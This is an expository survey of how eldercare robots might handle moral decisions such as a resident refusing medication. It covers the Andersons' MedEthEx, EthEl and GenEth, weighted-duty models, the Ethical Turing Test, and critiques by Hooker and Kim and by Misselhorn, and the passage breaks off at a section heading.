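# Moral decision-making in eldercare robots: recognising situations and choosing actions

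## The moral decisions an eldercare robot meets

Care robots assist, monitor, remind or keep company with people who need care, most of them old. Machine ethics, a field between philosophy and computer science, studies whether such a robot could have a moral capacity, the ability to detect the morally relevant features of a situation and let them determine its action. The term implies neither consciousness nor responsibility. *Machine Ethics in Care* (Misselhorn, 2024) sets out the usual argument for building robots with this capacity. Care robots could help frail people stay in their own homes for longer, but only if the robots don't need constant supervision by a carer, and an unsupervised robot will sooner or later face a situation in which a person's wishes, health, safety and privacy conflict.

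The standard test case is the medication dilemma, in which a robot reminds a resident to take a prescribed medicine and the resident refuses, or agrees but leaves the tablet untouched. Nallur, in *A Virtuous Care-Robot?*, a set of slides on experiments at University College Dublin, gives the robot three options. It can record the missed dose, which respects the resident's autonomy, the right to decide about one's own life. It can alert a care worker, which serves the resident's well-being. Or it can repeat the reminder, which also aims at well-being but leaves the choice with the resident. Repeating the reminder may avoid the conflict for one or two rounds, but in Nallur's model the loss of autonomy grows with every further reminder.

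Ramanayake and Nallur (2022), in *A Small Set of Ethical Challenges For Elder-care Robots*, take the case from earlier work by the machine ethicists Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, and ask what would change the answer. The drug matters most. If a missed dose could kill, one would expect the robot to alert someone, perhaps after a few more reminders to make sure the first got through. If the drug is a painkiller, the robot can leave the decision to the resident. The resident's state of mind matters too. They suggest that the robot should perhaps always put well-being first when dementia has taken away the resident's ability to decide, though this passes quickly over the fact that dementia comes in degrees. Simple rules do not settle the case either. Two of the rules in Nallur's medication robot are that it must not disobey the user and that it must alert a care worker when a resident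 has acknowledged a reminder but not taken the medicine. These rules conflict when a resident says "yes, later, and don't call the nurse".

Other situations pose similar choices. Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, asks how often and how obtrusively a robot should intervene when a person is not moving. Someone afraid of a fall may welcome being checked on, while someone who prizes independence may find it maddening. Whether the robot should also monitor a person's medical state all day and send the data to a hospital depends on how health is weighed against privacy. At night, a person with dementia may get up disoriented, and the robot must either guide them back to bed or wake the carer. In the interviews behind *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026), ten participants wanted the robot to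 involve the carer in certain cases, while one hoped it could get the person back to bed and let the carer sleep.

### Seven test situations

Ramanayake and Nallur collected seven such situations from the literature and from informal talks with care workers, older patients and their families. They suggest that manufacturers use the situations as design problems and that care homes use them to examine a robot before buying it. Three of the situations involve a telepresence robot, a video-call screen on wheels that a caller can steer remotely.

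| Situation | What pulls apart |
|---|---|
| A caller steers the robot into a common room where some residents do not want an outsider to see them | The caller's autonomy and the residents' privacy |
| The person receiving the call is visiting a bedridden resident who does not want to be seen | The autonomy of caller and receiver, and the bedridden resident's privacy |
| The receiver is in their own bedroom with a visitor | The autonomy of caller and receiver, and the visitor's privacy |
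| A monitoring robot follows its resident to the door of a bedridden neighbour | The resident's well-being and the neighbour's privacy |
| At night a robot picks up a possible emergency, but from the far side of the room, because the resident does not consent to close filming | The privacy and the well-being of the same person |
| A resident tells the monitoring robot to stay out of the bathroom | The resident's autonomy and well-being |
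| A resident does not take a medicine after a reminder | The resident's autonomy and well-being |

Each of these decisions depends on the details. A family member on the screen has a weaker claim to enter a sickroom than the resident's doctor. At the bathroom door, the robot could wait for the resident's average time plus one standard deviation before going in to check, or less if the resident has a history of falls. Outside the neighbour's room, it could protect both people by calling a care worker, but a needless call takes that worker away from somebody else. Ramanayake and Nallur add a fourth value, availability, for robots that run on batteries. Whether the robot may leave to recharge while its resident is in the bathroom depends partly on how much charge it has left, and at one per cent it has to go.

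They attach no correct answers to the situations. They want a robot's behaviour to be deliberate and its priorities explicit, so that a care home can compare them with its own policy, and they warn that being able to handle all seven situations does not make a robot ethical. The set can therefore show which value a robot favours, but not whether it favours the right one. It also leaves out deception, the infantilising of older people and the loneliness that overuse of robots may cause, because they believe better engineering cannot cure these.

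### From the missed tablet to the checked decision

A proposal for handling such cases has to cover several stages, which the missed tablet illustrates. First, the robot must recognise the situation. When a sensor detects that the tablet is still in its tray, the robot has to tell a refusal from a forgotten dose or a faulty reading, and recognise that the difference matters morally. Next, someone must supply the values, whether ethicists, care workers or the resident. Value elicitation is the process of finding out which values people hold and how they rank them, through interviews, surveys, workshops or training dialogues. A decision model then uses those values to choose among the options, by applying rules, calculating scores or comparing the case with earlier ones. Finally, the robot acts within the limits of its functions. For example, it cannot alert the staff if it has no way to contact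 them.

The last stage is to check whether the action was acceptable. The basic difficulty, according to Nallur, is a lack of ground truth, since the medication dilemma has no known correct answer. The Dublin group therefore ran simulations, asked two ethicists to rate the robot's behaviour, and tested the reactions of care workers and older adults. An error at an early stage carries through to the end, so even careful weighing of autonomy against health is useless if the robot has mistaken a dropped tablet for a swallowed one.

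### Principles, examples, or both

Much of the work on the decision model starts from the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who argued in 1930 that morality consists of several prima facie duties. A prima facie duty counts in favour of an action, but another duty can outweigh it. The duty to respect a refusal counts against calling the nurse, the duty to prevent harm counts for it, and which duty outweighs the other depends on the case. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress gave medicine a similar list in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979). Three of its principles recur in work on care robots: respect for autonomy; beneficence, the duty to promote a person's welfare; and non-maleficence, the duty to avoid causing or permitting harm. These principles are coarse, and none of them names privacy, which is central to five of the seven situations above. Misselhorn makes the same complaint and adds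 that dignity and bodily integrity are also missing.

Designers can build moral considerations into a machine in three ways. A top-down design starts with stated principles and derives a verdict on each case from them. In the simplest version, the principle is that actions with a certain feature are right, and the machine concludes that an action is right from the fact that it has that feature. Misselhorn's example is Jeremy, an advice program by the Andersons and Chris Armen that applies utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best balance of pleasure over suffering. For each option and each person affected, the user enters a score from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant) and a likelihood of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8.

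In the medication dilemma, an alert might score −0.8, because the resident would very probably (0.8) find it unpleasant (−1). If merely recording the missed dose carries a small chance (0.2) of great suffering (−2), recording scores −0.4, and the program would advise it. If the medicine is insulin and the chance is high (0.8), recording scores −1.6, and the program would advise the alert. The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends on who supplies the numbers. The Utilibot, a robot that Christopher Cloos proposed, would derive them from the user's pulse, blood pressure, heart trace and answers to a medical questionnaire, and choose the action with the greatest expected benefit to that one user. Misselhorn objects that the project gathers a mass of health data without addressing privacy.

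Prima facie duties fit the top-down pattern less neatly, because a duty that can be outweighed by another does not settle what to do by itself. The designer still needs a way to weigh the duties, and Ross's theory contains no formula for that. Another worry is that no finite set of principles can specify in advance which facts will matter, which is a form of what philosophers call the frame problem.

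A bottom-up design learns from examples. A neural network, for instance, learns from many human verdicts on particular cases and extends the pattern to new ones. The matching position in ethics is moral particularism, which denies that moral judgment consists in applying strict principles. Misselhorn thinks purely bottom-up designs are unsuitable for care because their actions are hard to predict or explain afterwards, and in 2019 wanted to confine them to the laboratory. The objection is strongest against neural networks, since a system that reasons from stored cases can at least identify the ones it relied on, as Nallur notes of the Dublin robot's case library.

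Hybrid designs fix a framework of values in advance and let the machine learn how to apply it. Misselhorn proposes a hybrid in which the robot learns how its user ranks the values. Nallur's hybrid combines fixed rules with expert verdicts on cases. Misselhorn thinks no design is best for every use. A robot that looks after one person at home might follow that person's ranking, but a self-driving car should not follow its owner's, because the car endangers strangers.

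### What such a robot would lack

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's *Moral Machines* (2009), which shaped the field's vocabulary, places machines along two dimensions rather than treating them as moral agents in the way people are. The dimensions are autonomy, or how far a machine acts unsupervised, and ethical sensitivity. A hammer has neither. A child safety lock has a little ethical sensitivity, which comes entirely from its designer and user, and Wallach and Allen call this operational morality. An autopilot acts unsupervised but has hardly any ethical sensitivity, while MedEthEx, a program for teaching medical ethics, has plenty but does nothing unsupervised. A robot facing the medication dilemma alone needs a fair amount of both. It would have functional morality, which requires the machine itself to process moral information.

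Functional morality falls well short of full moral agency. The robot Misselhorn describes can handle only care situations with one user. It has no consciousness, so it may register that an alert went against the resident's wishes but will feel no guilt. It also lacks free will, and it cannot reflect on the values it was given, justify them or change them by its own reasoning. Misselhorn considers this last limit an advantage in practice, because a robot that could question its moral decisions or choose to act immorally would put its user at risk. But it also means that people have to notice when the robot's values serve the resident badly, because the robot cannot. Responsibility also stays with people, and *Social Assistive Robots in Healthcare* assigns it to carers, designers and institutions.

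Misselhorn also distinguishes implicit from explicit moral agents, which helps in judging present products. An implicit moral agent is built to reflect certain values, such as safety. An explicit moral agent represents the options in a situation and chooses among them by moral criteria, much as a chess program represents the board and chooses among moves.

### What robots in use decide today

The robots now in older people's homes mostly remind, watch and talk. ElliQ, a tabletop device from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, looks like a small lamp beside a touch screen. It starts conversations unprompted, suggests exercises and reminds users to take their medication, according to *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Agencies in several US states provide it free, according to AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*. Hyodol, a talking doll that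 acts like a grandchild, also reminds people about meals and medicines. Its maker says around 14,500 are in use in South Korea (The Star, *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly*, 2026). People seem fairly willing to hand over this kind of task. *Generational Differences in the Acceptance of Care Robots Among Portuguese Adults* (Tavares de Carvalho, Raimundo and Piçarra, 2026) surveyed a small sample of 235 adults, mostly from around Lisbon, who accepted robot help with medication more readily than help with bathing or toileting.

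Nursing homes use a wider range of devices. Researchers at Stanford (2026) list devices in Japanese nursing homes that help staff lift residents or help residents move about, and sensors that alert staff when someone has left the bed or fallen. Their survey data date from 2017, when 26 per cent of homes reported using any robot (World Economic Forum, *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots*, 2021).

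More capable machines remain in trials. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) reports that a University of New Hampshire laboratory has placed a wheeled robot called Stretch in one couple's flat, where it prompts a man with dementia to exercise, eat and drink, and gives medication reminders. The report describes humanoids as still far from useful in most homes. Wangmo, Sieber and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the discourse on the use of social robot Pepper*, likewise write that robots able to adapt to the varied needs of older people are "yet to be available". Some research robots have also depended on human operators. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025), which presents a robot for managing medication in dementia care, mentions one such earlier robot, which gave help according to need.

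Even the simple products do some things unsupervised. ElliQ can track medications and notify a caregiver if its user feels unwell, though it cannot access financial data even when asked to (Berlinger, 2026, *Building a Companion*). Hyodol connects to a monitoring service that can request an emergency rescue when it detects no movement for a certain period (Asia Business Daily, *Goheung-gun Distributes 'Hyodoli' to Elderly Living Alone*). In a district of Hefei, in eastern China, plain door sensors alert a community worker after more than 24 hours without door activity, and relatives, community workers and officials then respond (People's Daily Online, 2026, *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care*).

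When a person is not moving, these systems wait for a fixed time that somebody set beforehand. Nothing in the accounts suggests that this time varies with the resident's wishes or history of falls. Hyodol's maker gets users' consent in advance to share certain recordings, on sleep, mood, meals and pain, with their welfare workers. All of this is implicit morality in Misselhorn's sense.

No product appears to have an explicit moral decision model. In 2022, Ramanayake and Nallur found no evidence of ethical reasoning in commercial care robots. In the systematic review *The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare*, Karaosman (2026) finds limited attention to ethical and legal aspects in current design. The 2026 reports on ElliQ and Hyodol describe reminders, alerts, consent and fixed limits, but no component that weighs a refusal against a risk to health. A company could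 have such a component without advertising it. Hyodol can also converse using ChatGPT, so its reply to someone who refuses a pill may come from a language model rather than a script that a designer approved.

Explicit models exist in research. In Scientific American, the Andersons describe a robot with an ethical principle that determines how often it reminds a patient to take medication.

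## Learning a principle from ethicists' judgments

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, used a program to derive that robot's principle from verdicts on particular cases. The Andersons think that ethics looks more contested than it is. In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, they compare it to the news, which covers disasters and leaves out what went well. Philosophers likewise discuss the hard cases and pass over the settled ones. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, hold that ethicists agree in many particular cases both on what matters and on what to do, and that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat each other. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) repeat the argument in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*. Where ethicists disagree, the Andersons would not let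 a machine decide.

Ross's theory gives no way to settle conflicts between prima facie duties. If ethicists agree on the answers to particular cases, we can look for a principle that yields all of those answers and use it to settle such conflicts. A robot can apply this principle to new cases and cite it when a resident asks why it called the nurse. Each part of the principle is based on particular cases, so the robot can cite those in its explanation too. The method depends on ethicists agreeing, which the Andersons mostly present as likely and tested once, with five ethicists.

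### MedEthEx and EthEl

Anderson, Anderson and Armen began this work with *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006). They thought that making ethics computable would benefit ethics as well as AI. Their program MedEthEx advises on a single dilemma, in which an adult patient has refused a treatment that a health-care worker recommended. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each option gets a score from −2 (serious violation) to +2 (full satisfaction) on each of three duties: respect for autonomy, non-maleficence and beneficence.

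This dilemma is so narrow that it has only 18 possible combinations of values. The team gave a learning program four of them with the right answers, and the same four reversed as examples of wrong answers. The program produced the principle that one should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would violate non-maleficence at all or beneficence severely. Here, a decision is fully autonomous if it is intentional, informed, and free of both outside pressure and inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear. The principle gave the right answer for the other 14 combinations.

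The right answers came from *Deciding for Others*, a 1989 book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and the team assumed that other bioethicists would agree with them. In one of the book's cases, an irrational fear of medicines leads a patient to refuse an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, and the worker should try again. In another, the patient refuses the same antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, and the worker should accept this even though the patient will probably die. The 14 correct answers show that one short rule can capture how Buchanan and Brock reason, but they are not evidence that the two are right.

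EthEl, short for "ethical elder care", applies the principle in a robot that faces the medication dilemma. The option to notify an overseer replaces the option to try again. According to Scientific American, the overseer, typically a doctor, enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause and how long that harm would take to develop, then the same two figures for the benefit. The program uses these to calculate how much weight each duty has as the hours pass. It issues a reminder once reminding is preferable to not reminding, and it notifies the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose a considerable benefit. The Andersons installed EthEl in Nao, a small humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran Robotics. Nao could walk up to the patient, bring the medicine and email the overseer.

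They also imagine a day in the life of a fuller version of the robot. A resident who is busy talking tells the robot that he will take his medicine later. The medicine is only for comfort, so the robot accepts the delay. After a while it reminds him again, because his doctor has indicated that he will soon be in a lot of pain without it. When he ignores the reminder, the robot explains why it can't accept another postponement, gets no response, and tells a nurse.

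The robot uses a modified version of MedEthEx's principle. MedEthEx accepts a fully autonomous refusal even when the patient will die. The robot's version assumes a competent adult but challenges a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely set back the patient's welfare, so it drops the condition that protected the religious patient. One argument for the change is that telling a nurse intrudes less than pressing a treatment on someone, and the nurse can still accept the refusal. But Buchanan and Brock were writing about persuasion by a health-care worker, and their answers do not obviously apply to reporting by a machine.

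### How GenEth derives a principle

MedEthEx's designers chose the duties and the scale beforehand. Their later program, GenEth, starts with neither and builds both in a dialogue with an ethicist, who enters one case at a time.

GenEth describes an action as a tuple, an ordered list of whole numbers, one for each duty. A positive number means the action satisfies the duty, and a negative number means it violates the duty. Suppose the duties are, in order, to prevent harm, provide benefit and respect autonomy. If a missed dose would harm the resident, notifying the overseer might score (1, 0, −1) and not notifying (−1, 0, 1).

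A case is the difference between two such tuples. GenEth subtracts the worse action's tuple from the better action's, which here gives (2, 0, −2) because notifying is two degrees better on harm and two degrees worse on autonomy. Subtracting in the reverse order gives a negative case, (−2, 0, 2), which the finished principle must reject.

The principle itself is a test, p, that comes out true if action a₁ is ethically preferable to action a₂:

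p(a₁, a₂) ← (Δd₁ ≥ v₁₁ ∧ … ∧ Δdₘ ≥ v₁ₘ) ∨ … ∨ (Δd₁ ≥ vₙ₁ ∧ … ∧ Δdₘ ≥ vₙₘ)

Δd₁ is the difference between the two actions on the first duty, and each v is a lower bound, the smallest difference allowed. The sign ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". Each bracket is a clause that sets a lower bound for every duty, and an action has to meet all the bounds in at least one clause. A bound at the bottom of its range excludes nothing, so in practice it is left out.

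GenEth finds the bounds using inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that infers logical rules from positive and negative examples. It starts with every bound at its minimum, so the principle accepts any pair of actions. It then raises the bounds until the principle rejects all the negative cases. If this also makes the principle reject a positive case, GenEth adds a clause that covers the case and raises that clause's bounds too. It stops when the principle accepts every positive case and no negative one.

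In the medication dilemma, the first case was the harmful missed dose. In the second, the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the ethicist judged that the robot should not notify anyone. GenEth had recorded only harm and benefit so far, and not notifying was no better than notifying on either, so the ethicist added respect for autonomy as a feature. In the third case, the medicine would eliminate debilitating symptoms, and the ethicist chose to notify. On a scale from −1 to 1, this case had the same values as the second but the opposite verdict. GenEth flags such contradictions, and the ethicist must then change a verdict or find a difference between the cases. Here the ethicist distinguished the cases by widening the scale for benefit to −2 to 2.

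The resulting principle, which Anderson and Anderson print in full, has three clauses. One action is preferable to another if

- it does better on preventing harm by at least 1; or
- it does better on benefit by at least 3; or
- its differences are at least −1 on harm, −3 on benefit and −1 on autonomy.

| Case | Preferable action | Difference (harm, benefit, autonomy) | Clause it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
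| Missing the dose would harm the patient | Notify | (2, 0, −2) | First |
| Missing the dose would cost a small benefit | Do not notify | (0, −2, 2) | Third |
| Missing the dose would cost a considerable benefit | Notify | (0, 4, −2) | Second |

The robot should notify the overseer if this prevents harm or saves a considerable benefit, and otherwise accept the refusal. In another case, the patient did not respond to the reminder at all. This case had the same numbers as the refusal of the mild medicine, but the ethicist wanted the overseer to know, and so added a duty concerning interaction.

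The dialogue makes an ethicist's reasons explicit and exposes contradictory verdicts, but it does not check the numbers. Someone still has to decide that a particular drug offers a benefit of 2 rather than 1, and under this principle that choice determines whether the robot tells the nurse about the refusal.

### Choosing among six actions

A principle of this form compares two actions at a time. A robot with more options can use it to sort them all and then perform whichever comes out on top. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, show one such decision by a Nao robot. Ten perceptions describe its situation. Two concern the battery, which may be low or full. Three concern the medicine: whether a reminder is due, whether the robot has given it and whether the patient has refused. The other five cover whether the patient has stayed still for too long, is engaged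 or isn't interacting, and whether the robot has given a warning and the patient has ignored it. From these perceptions the software fills in a table that scores six actions on seven duties. At reminder time, every action scores 0 on three of the duties, which concern harm, non-interaction and immobility. The scores on the other four are:

| Duty | Charge | Remind | Engage | Warn | Notify | Seek task |
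|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour commitments | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Maintain readiness | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Maximise good | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Respect autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

Across all seven duties, "remind" minus "charge" gives (2, −2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Reminding is two degrees better at honouring commitments and two degrees worse at keeping the robot ready for use. The slides show "remind" as the preferable action but omit the principle that ranked it. The general form still limits what that principle can contain. At least one clause must be satisfied by a difference of 2 on commitments and −2 on readiness, with no difference on the other duties. No clause may be satisfied by the reverse, (−2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). A clause requiring only an advantage of at least 1 on commitments would meet both conditions. It would also rank "remind" above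 the other four actions, since they all score −1 on that duty. Reminding would rank above seeking a task even though it does two degrees less good.

When the battery drains or the resident refuses, the robot's perceptions change, so the software fills in the table of scores again and the order of the actions may change. The team's architecture could repeat the decision about ten times a second. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes the system on a simulated Nao and notes that it can explain a choice by citing the principle and showing how two options compared on each ethical feature.

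Sorting works reliably only if the ranking is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. The GenEth paper treats the ranking as transitive, but lower bounds alone don't guarantee it. Suppose three actions score (1, −2, −1), (0, 2, 0) and (1, −2, 1) on harm, benefit and autonomy. Under the medication principle, the first beats the second because of harm, and the second beats the third because of benefit. But the first doesn't beat the third, which scores the same on harm and benefit and respects autonomy more. A routine that compared only neighbours in the list could leave the first action on top. The Andersons derived the principle for a choice between two options, where this problem can't arise. With six options, someone would have to check that the ranking is transitive.

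### Fixed weights and logical rules

A simpler design gives each duty a weight. Pontier and Hoorn (2012), in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*, used weights of 1 for autonomy, 0.74 for non-maleficence and 0.52 for beneficence. Their program rates how far an action serves each duty, from −1 to 1, multiplies each rating by the weight and adds the results. They tried it on six of Buchanan and Brock's cases. For the patient with an irrational fear of medicines, trying again scores −0.5 + 0.74 + 0.52 = 0.76, well above accepting the refusal. For the religious patient, accepting scores 1 − 0.74 − 0.52 = −0.26, so under the weights alone the worker would try again. Pontier and Hoorn therefore added a rule that gives two extra points to any action that fully respects autonomy. With this rule, the program matched the judgments in Buchanan and Brock's book in all six cases.

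Different weights would not have made the extra rule unnecessary. In another of the six cases, a man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy because he has convinced himself that he doesn't have it, and the right answer is to try again. With the ratings that Pontier and Hoorn use, this requires the combined weight of non-maleficence and beneficence to be greater than the weight of autonomy. The religious case requires it to be less than three quarters of the weight of autonomy. No positive weights satisfy both conditions. This fits a result that the Andersons report having proved in 2006, that linear weights cannot capture how the duties relate. That result is one of their reasons for using clauses.

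The match is also fragile. When one patient refuses simple surgery to remove a large growth from his face, the program only narrowly reaches the expected answer, which is to try again. It would have accepted the refusal if beneficence had a weight of 0.49 instead of 0.52. Pontier and Hoorn themselves wonder whether most lay people would question a refusal of life-saving medicine that the experts would accept, and whether a believer under pressure from a religious leader decides freely.

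Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri (2022), in *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior Under the Supervision of an Ethical Teacher*, also use inductive logic programming, but without numbers. Their robot learns rules in answer set programming, a form of logic programming that handles exceptions well because a rule can apply when the program cannot show that something is true. In their example, a resident called Carla asks the robot to fetch her some insulin from Dave, another resident. The situation is new to the robot, so it consults a human teacher, who asks whether Dave is diabetic. From six labelled examples, three of them unethical, the program learns that taking insulin from a person is unethical unless the robot knows that the person is not diabetic, so the robot does not take the insulin if it has no information.

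A second rule, from the COVID-19 pandemic, makes it unethical to help someone go out after testing positive. When a resident called Sara later asks for help getting to the gym, the robot recalls her positive test, refuses and explains why. Staff could easily read and correct such rules. They are also crude. The first ignores both Carla's need for insulin and Dave's willingness to share it. Dyoub and colleagues present the two cases as illustrations of ongoing work and name the scarcity of training examples as one of their challenges. Examples will probably always be scarce because the method depends on agreed verdicts.

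### The Ethical Turing Test

The Andersons devised an Ethical Turing Test to check GenEth's principles against the judgments of people other than the ethicist who helped derive them. Alan Turing proposed calling a machine intelligent if its conversation passed for a human's. The Andersons would call a machine ethical if it makes the same choices as an ethicist facing the same dilemmas. They chose ethicists because ordinary human conduct sets too low a standard.

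The test had 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: medication reminders, whether to reconsider a patient's refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered all of them. Of the 140 answers, 123 (88 per cent) agreed with GenEth's principles. All five ethicists agreed with the program on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11.

This is a promising result for such a small test, but the headline figure overstates how well the method did. One of the five ethicists was the project's own, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers (85 per cent), with individual rates from 75 to 89 per cent. In addition, 17 of the 28 questions were cases from which GenEth had derived its principles. On those questions the program was bound to reproduce the verdicts it had learned from, so the answers show whether other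 ethicists share those verdicts, not whether the principles extend to new cases.

The 11 unseen questions would show that, but Anderson and Anderson give no overall figure for them. They report only that the project's ethicist agreed with the program on all 11, which they call reassuring. Based on the published totals, the four outside ethicists could have agreed with the program in as few as 27 of their 44 answers to these questions (61 per cent), if all the disagreements fell there, or in all 44, if none did. Since GenEth's dilemmas offer two actions, guessing would score around 50 per cent.

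The ethicists disagreed most in the second domain, whether a health-care worker should try again after a patient refuses treatment. This matters because it is MedEthEx's original dilemma, on which the Andersons had assumed that bioethicists agree, and the source of EthEl's principle. The Andersons reply that the question is so sensitive that a machine is unlikely to face it unsupervised, and that the consensus was clearer in the other three domains, which include medication reminders. Their reply is reasonable but incomplete, because a medication robot faces a refusal of treatment whenever someone declines a tablet.

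The ethicists also judged written descriptions in which the relevant facts were already plain, so the test did not cover recognising a situation. No residents or care workers took part.

### Hooker and Kim's objection

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim credit the Andersons with doing more than anyone to develop machine ethics and agree that machines need principles. But they object to basing those principles on intuitions, even if agreement were perfect. The Andersons follow Ross, who held that the moral convictions of thoughtful, educated people are the data of ethics, as sense perceptions are the data of natural science. Hooker and Kim reply that an intuition is not an argument, and that experiments have shown that people's moral intuitions change with irrelevant details.

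The Andersons believe that long reflection gives ethicists an expertise that other people lack. Hooker and Kim respond with evidence that ethicists do no better than anyone else. This evidence is indirect because, as they concede in a footnote, the review they cite examines whether ethicists live up to their own beliefs, and people who judge well can still behave badly. GenEth partly guards against inconsistency by making the ethicist resolve contradictory verdicts, but it would not detect a bias that ran consistently through all of them.

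*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) further argues that whether experts' opinions match what is right is an open question, which can be answered only with valid principles that do not rest on those opinions. The Andersons do not explain where such principles would come from. The Ethical Turing Test cannot answer this question, because it compares principles drawn from ethicists' verdicts with more ethicists' verdicts.

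The Andersons would not let machines decide cases on which ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim object that a machine may be in a situation where not choosing is itself a choice. The Andersons do not seem to have answered this directly. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a reply to other critics, they maintain that a machine should not act unsupervised without a consensus. Hooker and Kim's objection seems right about the medication dilemma. A robot alone with a resident who has refused insulin either tells somebody or doesn't, and switching it off amounts to not telling. The Andersons' rule works better as advice on where to deploy robots than as an instruction to one already alone with a resident. Misselhorn has three further objections to their approach, which lead to a design based on the user's own values.

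Hooker and Kim also think that scores misrepresent autonomy. They imagine a company that gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison, because this will please the media and raise the share price for its ten thousand shareholders. If each shareholder's gain counts as 1, the violation of the manager's autonomy must count as −10,001 to outweigh the gains. With a single shareholder, −2 would be enough. It makes no sense for the worth of one person's autonomy to depend on how many others would profit from violating it.

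This is a good objection to any method that adds up scores, such as Pontier and Hoorn's without the extra rule. It works less well against GenEth, whose clauses set separate lower bounds. If every clause contained a strict bound on autonomy, no amount of benefit could outweigh a serious violation, but the method doesn't ensure this. In the medication principle above, the clause on considerable benefit has no bound on autonomy, so a large enough benefit always outweighs a violation.

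Hooker and Kim propose replacing intuitions with tests of consistency in the tradition of Immanuel Kant. They treat an action as a plan of the form "if these reasons apply, do this". The reasons must still make sense if everyone who has them acts on them. This rules out lying for convenience, because if everyone did it, nobody would believe the lies. The plan must also not interfere with other people's plans, which is what respect for autonomy means in this theory. Among the plans that pass both tests, the agent chooses an action that can reasonably be expected to do the most good.

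Hooker and Kim apply this to the mild medicine in GenEth's dialogue, which would only make the patient more comfortable. The Andersons take it as settled that the robot should not notify anyone, because notifying would violate the patient's autonomy. Hooker and Kim trace this verdict to Buchanan and Brock's book and find no support for it there beyond Buchanan and Brock's opinion. On Hooker and Kim's own account, notifying does not violate the patient's autonomy. The patient may prefer that the overseer not know, but a preference is not a plan of action, and the message does not stop the patient from doing anything. Since taking the medicine brings some benefit, their principles favour notifying, the opposite of what GenEth learned.

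This shows how much depends on the meaning of autonomy, and it doesn't clearly favour Hooker and Kim. A resident who says "don't call the nurse" wants some control over who knows about her health, which is hard to account for in a theory that counts only interference with actions. Hooker and Kim's method also still requires human judgment. A programmer has to work out what the real plan is and what it is reasonable to believe, and they don't analyse what counts as interference.

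A harder version of the case is more useful to a designer. Suppose the patient loses some privileges because of a report to the overseer. Notifying then interferes with the patient's plans, unless the patient agreed to the arrangement beforehand. The rule becomes to notify the overseer if the patient has given informed consent to notification and has not taken the medicine on time. For the consent to be real, Hooker and Kim say, staff should talk the matter over with the patient instead of handing over a stack of papers to sign, and the patient must have a realistic alternative to agreeing.

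## Adapting to the values of the person cared for

Hooker and Kim would have staff ask a patient beforehand whether the robot may report a missed dose. Catrin Misselhorn, a philosopher at the University of Göttingen, proposes a broader approach in which the robot finds out how its user ranks autonomy, health, privacy and other values, and acts on that ranking when the two are alone. Three objections to the Andersons lead her to this design.

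### Objections to relying on ethicists

Misselhorn doubts that ethicists have the expertise the Andersons credit them with, since ethicists disagree far more than specialists in other fields. She adopts the political philosopher John Rawls's explanation that moral evidence is complex, people who agree on what matters still weigh it differently, and each person judges from a whole life's experience. Rawls did not conclude from such disagreement that nothing is right or wrong. Misselhorn infers that people have a right to make their own moral decisions, and that this right matters most when a decision mainly affects the person making it.

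Misselhorn also relies on normative individualism, a premise she takes from the philosopher Dietmar von der Pfordten. It holds that a moral decision must be justified by the concerns and interests of the people it affects. In eldercare, these are the person in need of care, the relatives and the carers, and the simplest way to learn their concerns is to ask them. A panel of ethicists that decided without them would be paternalistic even if it decided well. The Andersons have since worked on combining ethical principles with crowd-sourced public opinion, but Misselhorn thinks this merely adds the majority's view to the experts'.

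Her other two objections are that the Andersons use too few values and that their rules are too rigid. The three duties do not separate physical health from mental well-being, and they do not obviously cover company or play. Once GenEth has learned a principle, the robot applies it to every user alike. A resident who would rather bear some pain than have the robot tell a nurse gets the same treatment as one who would want the nurse at once.

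The Andersons could answer much of this. The complaint about too few values fits MedEthEx better than GenEth, which lets the ethicist add duties during the dialogue. They could also make a fixed principle respond to individuals, for instance if ethicists agreed that a report violates autonomy more seriously when the resident has asked for privacy beforehand. But somebody would then have to find out what each resident wants, and Misselhorn's design provides a way to do that. On expertise, the Andersons could point out that outside ethicists mostly agreed with GenEth's answers. But Misselhorn's main point is about who is entitled to set the weights, and ethicists could all agree and still lack the authority to decide how much a stranger should care about privacy.

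### Capabilities and the four steps

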